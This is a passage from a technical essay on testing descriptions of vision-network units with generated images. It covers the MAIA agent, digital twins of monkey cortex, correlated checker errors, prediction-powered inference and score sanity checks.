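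The models actually overlap less than this. The versions of CLIP differ in size and training data, and SDXL has also learned from images, which may correct some confusions in its text encoders. Kopf and colleagues used CLIP similarity to choose a generator and a prompt template, but not to score descriptions. It could still have influenced their results by favouring a generator whose errors CLIP doesn't detect.

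CoSy's comparison of description methods, though imperfect, makes it unlikely that sharing CLIP with the image generator gives a method a large advantage. INVERT, which doesn't use CLIP, matched or beat CLIP-Dissect, which does, on five of the six networks. The comparison is imperfect because the methods choose from different word lists and INVERT selects its labels by AUC, the measure CoSy uses.

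The overlap could be more serious when the tested units are in CLIP. *Letting the neural code speak* mentions earlier work on CLIP units that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and written text. Such a unit might respond to the word "boat" on a sign, and a CLIP-based checker might accept the sign as a picture of a boat for the same reason. The tester would then miss that "boats" is an incomplete description.

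### One model that runs the whole experiment

In the methods so far, a fixed program chooses which images to make. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024), a vision-language model chooses them. The system, MAIA, gives OpenAI's GPT-4V a unit to explain and a set of tools. GPT-4V writes short programs that call the tools, receives the resulting images and activations, and revises its hypothesis until it produces a final description.

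GPT-4V often starts by retrieving the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most. It can then use Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate new images or InstructPix2Pix to edit existing ones. For a unit that seemed to respond to bow ties, it tested images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child. This is useful because it separates the effect of the bow tie from that of its wearer.

The danger is confirmation bias. Once GPT-4V has produced the description "bow ties", its prompts to the image generator may include many bow ties and no scarves or collars. If the generator draws a scarf by mistake, the earlier description may bias GPT-4V toward labeling it a bow tie.

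Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore added a tool that sends images to a new instance of GPT-4V, which has no access to the earlier experiments. The hypothesis can't bias the new instance, but it has the same weaknesses in recognising images. If GPT-4V generally mistakes grand pianos for harpsichords, the new instance will too.

GPT-4V also decides when to use this tool. Rott Shaham and colleagues observed that it did so when earlier hypotheses had failed or the images were complicated. But confirmation bias is most dangerous when a wrong hypothesis seems to be succeeding, and in that case little would prompt GPT-4V to request a second description.

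The MAIA paper reports that MAIA still needs human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from small samples. Among its image tools, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was unreliable for requests such as "a flagpole without a flag", and InstructPix2Pix sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much of the picture. Instructing MAIA to replace things rather than remove them ("replace the bowtie with a plain shirt") helped, but some edits still failed. Stronger models now exist for all of these jobs and would probably fail less often, but the check still wouldn't be independent if one model did everything.

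#### Tests against something outside the loop

Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial units to compare MAIA's descriptions with known answers. Each unit combines Grounded DINO, a detector that searches an image for whatever a text names, with a model that outlines what the detector finds. The text determines what the unit responds to, and the detector's confidence is the unit's activation. Some units respond to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two, such as trains or instruments, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

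Human judges saw the true rule beside two descriptions and chose the description that matched it better. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons. Human experts, using the same tools as MAIA, had described a quarter of the units, and the judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to the experts' in 53% of comparisons.

This is much better evidence than GPT-4V's own verdict, because people compared the descriptions with a rule that GPT-4V hadn't written. But the judges chose the better of two descriptions, so we don't know how many of MAIA's were right. The rules also cover only simple concepts that the detector can find, which are probably easier than average for a generator to draw and for GPT-4V to recognise.

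The correct descriptions of real units were not known, so Rott Shaham and colleagues tested how well each description predicted activations. For each description from MAIA, MILAN and a human expert, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts that should activate the unit and seven that should not. From all 42 prompts, another instance of GPT-4 picked the seven that fitted each description best and the seven that fitted it worst. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 then generated the images.

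Pooling the prompts helps expose incomplete descriptions. If a unit responds to trains and dogs, one of the seven unrelated images for the description "trains" may come from a dog prompt, and the dog will activate the unit. But the pool contains a dog prompt only if another description led to one. If all three descriptions omit dogs, the test will probably miss them too.

MAIA's descriptions outscored MILAN's on all three networks and often matched the experts'. GPT-4 may turn MAIA's descriptions into prompts more easily than MILAN's because GPT-4V, a closely related model, wrote them. This could account for some of MAIA's lead.

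One of the tool experiments has the same problem as LINE. Rott Shaham and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DALL·E 3 inside MAIA, found that the descriptions scored higher, and concluded that better tools would improve MAIA. But DALL·E 3 also generated the images for the scoring, so the gain could come from a better generator, from using the same generator in MAIA and in the scoring, or from both.

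Another experiment avoided this by judging MAIA on how much it improved a classifier's accuracy. The researchers trained the classifier to recognize four dog breeds from artificial images in which each breed usually appeared against a particular background, then tested it on images with the backgrounds switched. MAIA examined 50 units and selected 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A classifier that used only those 22 units was 83.7% accurate, compared with 73.1% for the original and 78.6% for a selection based on MILAN's descriptions.

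The accuracy is measured against the known breeds in the test images, not GPT-4V's opinion. If GPT-4V had badly misread its experiments, the selected units probably wouldn't have done so well. The result supports MAIA's judgment about which units depend on the background, but it doesn't test the wording of the descriptions.

#### Open versions of the agent

In 2025, Camuñas and colleagues presented OpenMAIA, a version of MAIA based on open-source models. Zaigrajew and colleagues group the two as systems that let a language model freely use tools for selecting, generating and editing images. Open models should make it easier for researchers to assign the jobs to different models and compare the results. But replacing GPT-4V with one open model that does every job would be just as circular.

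*AnyBottle* (2026) also uses a MAIA agent, with a vision-language model that runs locally. The list of tools in its instructions doesn't include a second model instance for describing images. After 25 rounds, the agent is prompted to conclude, and it must give its confidence from 0 to 100 with a short reason. A score of 95 indicates high confidence in the evidence, but the same model chose the experiments and interpreted the images. Before relying on such scores, a tester would have to compare them with the agent's success rate, for example on units with known rules.

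### Testing a description on a model of the monkey cortex

In *Letting the neural code speak*, even the unit under test is partly a prediction. The study describes neurons in the monkey visual areas V1 and V4 using digital twins, which are neural networks that have learned to predict the neurons' recorded responses.

The twin first identifies the 15 images, out of 1.2 million from ImageNet, that it predicts will activate a neuron most. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a vision-language model, captions these images, writes a description from the captions and turns the description into prompts. Imagen 4.0 generates new images from the prompts, and the twin predicts the neuron's response to them. For neurons with enough baseline activity, the study repeats these steps with the 15 images predicted to activate them least.

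Gemini is used for several steps here, but there is less opportunity for confirmation bias than with GPT-4V in MAIA. Gemini writes each description once, without access to the test results, and the twin's output is a number that needs no interpretation.

The table shows the share of neurons for which the best generated image, after adjustments to its position, size and angle, produced an extreme response. The thresholds for an extreme response come from the predicted responses to natural images.

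| Area and target | Images from the description | Random photographs, adjusted the same way |
|---|---|---|
| V4, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V1, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V4, below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The gaps are large, but the paper warns that the models share biases. The training data of Gemini, Imagen and the ResNet50 inside the V4 twin all overlap heavily with ImageNet, which also supplied the photographs. Features common in ImageNet are therefore easy for Gemini to describe, for Imagen to draw and for the twin to represent, so the models may agree more than they would on unfamiliar images.

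The paper replies that the random photographs went through the same twin and reached the extremes far less often. This is a good argument that the twin's biases alone don't explain the result. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Imagen's style, because the random photographs weren't generated. Images generated from other neurons' descriptions would be a closer control, since they would share the style and differ only in content.

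A description could also fit the twin better than the neuron. The study kept only neurons whose predicted and recorded responses correlated above 0.4, which left 84% of the V1 neurons and 52% of those in V4. At a correlation of 0.4, the predictions account for only 16% of the variation in the recorded responses. The monkeys never saw the generated images. The paper notes that other researchers have confirmed the predictions of similar twins in living animals, but it calls a direct test an essential next step.

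Some support comes from outside the models. The descriptions of V1 neurons mostly name edges at particular angles, fine or coarse patterns, and contrast. Neuroscientists found these preferences with electrodes decades before vision-language models existed. Their recordings support the general kind of description, though not the description of any particular neuron.

### How much independence is enough?

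Someone who uses these methods could object that no checker is fully independent. Most large vision models have learned from similar web images, and even two people who have never seen a harpsichord may make the same mistake. It seems right that dependence is a matter of degree, and that a tester should measure it instead of rejecting every check that involves a related model. A simple formula shows what to measure.

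Let two checkers each accept a wrong image with probability m, and let r be the correlation between their errors on wrong images. The probability that both accept the same wrong image is

$$P(\text{both accept}) = m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

With m = 0.2 and 30 wrong images, a tester who keeps only images that both checkers accept can expect these results:

| Correlation between errors (r) | Both accept a wrong image | Wrong images left out of 30 |
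|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 3.6 |
| 1 | 20% | 6 |

At r = 1, the second checker adds nothing. At r = 0.5, it still removes two of the five wrong images that the first checker would miss out of every 25, so a second checker can be worth using even if it isn't fully independent of the first.

The search by Bohacek and colleagues gives a rough idea of how correlated generators' errors are. The errors of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were much more similar to those of Stable Diffusion 2.1 than to those of PixArt or Kandinsky. A generator from another family is therefore more independent than another version of the same one, though it still shares many errors.

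The evidence for vision-language models is less direct. All three that Kamath and colleagues used as checkers did worse on images from generators newer than the checkers. *Letting the neural code speak* cites research showing that vision-language models tend to focus on objects and scenes at the expense of exact shapes, and are unreliable about position and orientation. Two such models may therefore both accept an image in which the right objects are in the wrong places.

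The weak correlation between the nine scores in *JoLT* does not show that their errors are independent, because it measures how similarly the scores rate images. Two scores can differ on most images and still both accept a grand piano as a harpsichord. There is no good basis here for choosing a value of r for two vision-language models.

How often each checker agrees with people doesn't determine how much their errors overlap either. If two checkers each agree with people on 90% of images, their errors could fall on the same 10% of images or have no images in common.

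Human labels for the same images can settle this, because they show which wrong images each checker accepts and how many both accept. In the opening example, the labels would show that one checker caught 24 of the 30 wrong images and the other caught 6. The 95% confidence intervals for these catch rates are about 63% to 90% and 10% to 37%, so 100 labelled images would be enough to tell the checkers apart.

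However, the labelled images have to resemble those in the test. A checker may catch nearly every error in pictures of mugs and boats but miss errors in pictures of harpsichords because it has the same misconceptions about them as the generator. Shared errors seem most likely for rare concepts, since both models had few examples to learn from, and a general sample of images will contain very few of these concepts.

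## How can a test be protected from generator errors?

No tester can prevent every generator error, but a tester can record the errors and keep them from deciding the result. This takes six steps:

1. Write down what the description predicts, including which images should leave the unit inactive.
2. Draw images for each prediction from several different prompts.
3. Label what each image actually shows, without access to the activations.
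4. Before measuring any activation, fix the rule for excluding images and the number of correct images the test needs.
5. Report q, the share of correct images, beside the score.
6. Return "not testable" if too few images are correct.

For "boat", the predictions might be that boats on lakes and boats on trailers activate the unit, while empty lakes and empty trailers don't. The rival description "water" makes the opposite prediction for boats on trailers and for empty lakes, so those two groups will distinguish the two descriptions. If nobody can say which images a description rules out, as with "similar patterns", the test can stop at the first step.

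Labelling has to be blind to activations because a labeller can easily find fault with an image that failed to activate the unit. The labeller might count a boat in fog as a boat if its activation is high and as a failed image if it is low. Suppose a description is wrong, and its 50 images activate the unit no more than control photographs do, so the AUC is 0.5. Excluding the ten images with the lowest activations raises the AUC to 0.6, and excluding the lowest 25 raises it to 0.75.

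Excluding whole descriptions can have the same effect. Ji and colleagues discard descriptions whose images activate the unit less often than average, then recalculate the average from the rest. In a ResNet-50, this verification step raised the share of strongly activating images from 73% to 86%. Removing low scores raises an average even if the remaining descriptions are no better than before. The step also brought the descriptions of output units slightly closer to the true class names, so it probably does remove some wrong ones. But the same descriptions would probably score below 86% on new images. A second set of images, used only for the final score, would avoid this bias.

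Reporting q changes how a reader interprets the score. An AUC of 0.74 is evidence against a description if all 50 images are correct, but if only 25 are correct, it is compatible with an excellent description and a poor generator. A result of "not testable" applies only to the generator and prompts used in the test, so the tester should name both.

### Three ways to use the labels

In the harpsichord test, 25 of 50 images are correct and the AUC is 0.74. The simplest correction is to drop the failed images and calculate the AUC from the rest, which gives 0.98. This requires no assumption about what the failed images show, but it works badly when q is small. If only three images are correct, one odd image can move the AUC by a third.

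The tester can also solve the formula for mixed images for the unknown score:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{correct}} = \frac{\text{AUC} - (1-q)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{failed}}}{q} = \frac{0.74 - 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5} = 0.98$$

This inversion requires q but not a label for each image, so a tester could apply it to a published score after estimating q from new images made with the same generator and prompt. A tester who has both the labels and the activations has no reason to use the inversion, because inserting the measured AUC of the failed images gives exactly the same result as dropping those images.

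The inversion depends heavily on the assumed score of the failed images. If they really scored 0.68, perhaps because they showed pianos, the test would give 0.83 and the formula would return 1.16, which is impossible for an AUC. If they scored 0.26, the test would give 0.62 and the formula would return 0.74, which looks plausible but is far too low. Errors in the assumed score matter more when q is small. An error of 0.05 shifts the result by 0.05 at q = 0.5, but by 0.20 at q = 0.2.

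Regression makes use of the failed images instead of discarding them. The tester fits the activations to what each image actually shows:

$$\text{activation} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{boat}} \times (\text{boat present}) + \beta_{\text{water}} \times (\text{water present}) + \text{error}$$

In the crossed design for boats and water, the unit responded only to water, but 40% of the images for "boat without water" contained water. With 50 images per prompt, sorting them by content moves 20 images into another group:

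| Actual content | Images | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| Boat and water | 70 | 1 |
| Boat without water | 30 | 0 |
| Water without a boat | 50 | 1 |
| Neither | 50 | 0 |

The regression now correctly returns a boat effect of 0 and a water effect of 1. Sorting by prompt had given 0.2 and 0.8.

This correction works only if some of the images show a boat without water. If every "boat without water" image contained water, a unit that responds to either boats or water would produce the same data as a unit that responds only to water. The regression would return a boat effect of 0 for both, although a boat on a trailer would activate the first unit.

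Wrong labels bring back part of the original error. Suppose the checker overlooks the water in 10 of the 20 misdrawn images. The group labeled as dry boats then has 40 images with a mean activation of 0.25. With these groups, the formula for the crossed design gives a boat effect of ½[(1 − 1) + (0.25 − 0)] = 0.125.

Even perfect labels don't help if the correct images differ in some way that nobody labelled. For example, the generator may draw large ships on water and rowing boats elsewhere. A unit that responds to ships will then be active only for boats on water. The formula gives boat and water an effect of 0.5 each, and the tester concludes that the unit responds only when both are present, although a ship in dry dock would activate it. Dropping failed images has the same weakness, since the harpsichords the generator draws correctly may all be close-ups of the keyboard.

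### Correcting the checker with a small human audit

All three corrections need labels, and a large test will get most of them from a model. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how a small set of human labels can correct a large set of machine labels. The tester measures the checker's average error on the images that people have labelled and subtracts it from the checker's result on the others. For the share of correct images, this gives

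$$\hat q = \text{checker's share}_{N} - \big(\text{checker's share}_{n} - \text{people's share}_{n}\big)$$

where n is the number of images with both kinds of label and N is the number with machine labels only.

Suppose a tester has 50 images for each of 44 descriptions, 2,200 in all. People label a random 200 of them and accept 132 (66%). The checker accepts 142 of the same 200 (71%), because it wrongly accepts 12 and wrongly rejects 2. It accepts 69% of the remaining 2,000. The corrected estimate is 69% − (71% − 66%) = 64%.

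The 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat q \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s^2_{\text{error}}}{n} + \frac{s^2_{\text{checker}}}{N}}$$

The checker's error on an image is 1 if it wrongly accepts the image, −1 if it wrongly rejects it and 0 if it agrees with people. The variance of these errors is 14/200 − 0.05² = 0.0675, and the variance of the checker's labels is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.214.

| Labels | Estimate of q | 95% interval |
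|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels | 0.66 | 0.59 to 0.73 |
| 2,000 machine labels | 0.69 | 0.67 to 0.71 |
| Both, combined | 0.64 | 0.60 to 0.68 |

The interval from the machine labels alone is the narrowest, but it is misleading because it accounts for chance and not for the checker's bias. Without machine labels, people would have to label about 500 images to get an interval as narrow as the combined one.

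The benefit depends on how often the checker agrees with people. If it disagreed with them on 40 of the 200 images instead of 14, the interval would be almost as wide as with human labels alone, and a still worse checker could make it wider than that. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies both of the checker's shares by a weight λ, which it sets automatically. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1 it is the original formula. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased even when the machine labels are biased. With a suitable λ, the estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone.

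The human sample must be chosen at random from the same images, and the tester must not have used it to tune the checker. The result is an average over all 44 descriptions, so it can show that one description method produces phrases that are harder to draw than another's. The audit includes only four or five images per description, which is too few to show whether the generator can draw a harpsichord, so a description whose individual score matters needs its own audit.

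Human labels contain errors too. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that paid online raters were wrong about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". The paper combines several ratings using Bayes' rule, which takes into account how common the concept is. Suppose two of three raters say that an image shows a harpsichord. A majority vote would accept the image. At that error rate, Bayes' rule gives a 96% probability that the two are right if 80% of the images show harpsichords, but only 6% if 1% of them do, as might be the case in a collection of photographs.

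### Can the score tell when a description is too broad or too narrow?

Correct labels are of little use if the score doesn't change when the description is wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two sanity checks of the score. The Missing Labels Test deletes half of a known concept's labels to imitate a description that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds the label to random images until twice as many have it, which imitates a description that is too broad. In each test, the score should fall by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

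The results are averages over eight settings with vision and language models. The last row shows recall, the share of strongly activating images that fit the description. Human raters measure roughly the same thing when they see only a unit's top images.

| Score | Units whose score fell, labels missing | Units whose score fell, extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Overlap divided by combined area | 94% | 100% |
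| AUC, as in CoSy | 53% | 100% |
| MAD | 60% | 99% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |

AUC and MAD reliably detect descriptions that are too broad but often miss those that are too narrow. Only five of the 18 scores in the study, including correlation, passed both checks. Correlation was also the best at ranking correct descriptions of known units above wrong ones, averaging 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.76 for CoSy's AUC and 0.70 for MAD.

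This is because most concepts are rare. Suppose 50 of 50,000 photographs show a boat and all 50 activate the unit more than any other photograph, so the AUC is 1. Deleting 25 of the boat labels adds 25 boats to the 49,950 photographs without boats, which lowers the AUC only to 0.99975. If 10,000 photographs showed boats, deleting half of the labels would lower it to 0.944. Adding 50 random photographs to the original 50 boats lowers the AUC much more, to about 0.75, because half of the labelled images are then ordinary ones.

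A generated-image test starts with missing labels. In a test for boats, for example, only the generated images are labeled as boats, although some of the control photographs show boats too. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that AUC and MAD suit such a test because missing labels hardly affect them.

The good results for extra labels don't fully apply to generated images, because the Extra Labels Test adds images at random. If a generator draws only dogs for "animal", nothing would lower a dog unit's score.

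Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining precision and recall. Precision, the share of a description's images that activate the unit, can be measured with drawings, and recall can be measured with photographs. Their harmonic mean, called F1, is high only if both are high. The next table applies this to the toy pet unit, which responds to two dogs and a cat.

| Description and drawings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
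|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog", drawn as dogs | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| "Pet", drawn as dogs and cats | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Animal", half of the drawings show pets | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "Animal", all of the drawings show dogs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The combination exposes "dog" as too narrow. It also exposes "animal" as too broad, but only if the drawings are varied.

### Comparing the result with something outside the test

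A second generator is the easiest outside check to add. If the correct images from both generators activate the unit equally, one generator's peculiarities are unlikely to explain the result. A difference in activation is harder to interpret, because generators also differ in style. Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed that Stable Diffusion 1.5 tends to produce realistic photographs, while SDXL and FLUX.1-dev produce more stylised images, with FLUX.1-dev's looking the most like film stills.

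A tester can measure how often the whole procedure gives the wrong answer by running it on units whose rule is known. Output units and the artificial units from the MAIA study both work, especially if the tester also tries wrong descriptions closely related to the right one. For example, a detector that searches for water can stand in for a water unit. If the procedure accepts "boat" as its description, it doesn't control for unrequested context, such as the water around a boat, and a pass for "boat" on a hidden unit is weak evidence that the unit detects boats. The error rate for hidden units may be higher, since the known concepts are mostly easy to draw.

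Photographs are the most direct check because they show whether a result holds without a generator. Astolfi and colleagues compared real and generated images for concept vectors rather than neurons. They used 41 concepts: 13 textures, 10 materials, 10 ImageNet categories and 8 concepts with photographs from search engines. Each has a related ImageNet class, such as "dalmatian" for "dotted". They took activations from two late layers in each of four image classifiers and calculated each concept's vector once from real images and once from generated ones.

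They measured how similar the two vectors are and how stable they are across samples. They also measured whether a concept has the same importance for its class with both vectors, and whether that importance changes by the same amount when an editing model removes the concept from the class's photographs.

The average similarity was 0.54 to 0.59, but similarity varied widely between concepts. It was between 0.70 and 0.82 for "guitarist", depending on the generator, and between 0.16 and 0.31 for "cast iron". The low scores for cast iron may be partly due to the prompt template, which treated it as an object to be shown "in action and in its natural setting".

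| | Flux | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute difference in importance from real images | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.041 | – |
| Average fall in importance after removing the concept | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.031 |

When the vector came from real images, removing the concept from the photographs lowered its importance by only 0.031 on average. Replacing the real images with generated ones changed importance by about as much, 0.04. The comparison is rough, because rises and falls can cancel out in the second row but not in the first. When the vector came from generated images, removing the concept had only about half the effect it had with real ones.

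These differences don't show that the generated images were wrong. The real collections were small and probably had typical backgrounds of their own, and two such collections would also differ somewhat from each other. But the results are a good reason to check a sample of concepts before using generated images in place of photographs.

### Costs, and when photographs are the better test

Generating test images takes little time or money. Astolfi and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one consumer graphics card to generate all their Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 images. GPT-Image-1 took another 8 hours and cost about $150, including the edited photographs. Generation takes more computing time when a method searches for descriptions as well as testing them, and it accounts for 88% of LINE's computing time.

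Human labels take more work to collect. If three people label 200 images for each of 100 descriptions, they make 60,000 judgments. Auditing a tenth of the images reduces this to 6,000 but leaves only about 20 audited images per description.

In the crowd-sourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three people label a whole collection of photographs for one description of one unit would cost about $600. They reduced the cost of their full comparison from $108,000 to $720, or about $4 per description. Most of the saving comes from showing raters mainly photographs that activate the unit strongly, that SigLIP associates with the description, or both. Each photograph gets a weight that compensates for its higher or lower chance of selection. These weights are essential, because in the sanity checks, unweighted correlation failed the Extra Labels Test when half of the images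 were a unit's top images and the other half were random.

Photographs are the better test whenever a collection contains enough examples of the concept. They are also better for descriptions that people can apply but generators can't draw, such as "white areas", and for broad descriptions, such as "animal", if the collection covers more of the range than the generator does. The same is true for networks that process specialised images, such as medical and satellite images, which Zaigrajew and colleagues name as fields that may lack good generators.

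A tester can't use a photo collection to separate two concepts that nearly always occur together in it. If the collection has thousands of boats on water and five on dry land, labelling every picture won't settle whether a unit responds to the boats or the water. The tester then has to find more photographs of boats on land, or generate images of them and check each one for water.
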